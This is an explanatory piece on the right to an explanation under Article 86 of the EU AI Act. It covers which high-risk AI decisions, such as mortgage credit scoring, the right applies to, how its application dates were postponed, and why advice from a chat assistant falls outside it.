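Someone whose mortgage application is refused by a bank may have a legal right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. The article covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III, including those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a bank employee made the final decision.

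FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from a think tank that works on privacy law, shows that the Act's general application date, which Article 86 follows, remained 2 August 2026 after the EU amended the Act in July. But the rules that class Annex III systems as high-risk will not apply until 2 December 2027, because the amending regulation, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, postponed them. The right in Article 86 therefore probably applies formally now but will have little practical effect until then.

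Even after that, the Act will generally cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep using an older credit-scoring system for years without owing applicants an explanation under Article 86, though other laws might require one. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

An ordinary chat answer falls outside Article 86 because no organisation has made a decision about the user. Someone who asks which mortgage to take gets advice and then makes their own choice, however much they rely on the assistant. If a bank used the same assistant to judge whether applicants were creditworthy, a rejected applicant might be able to ask the bank to explain its decision, but a borrower who took the assistant's bad advice would have no such right against the company behind it.
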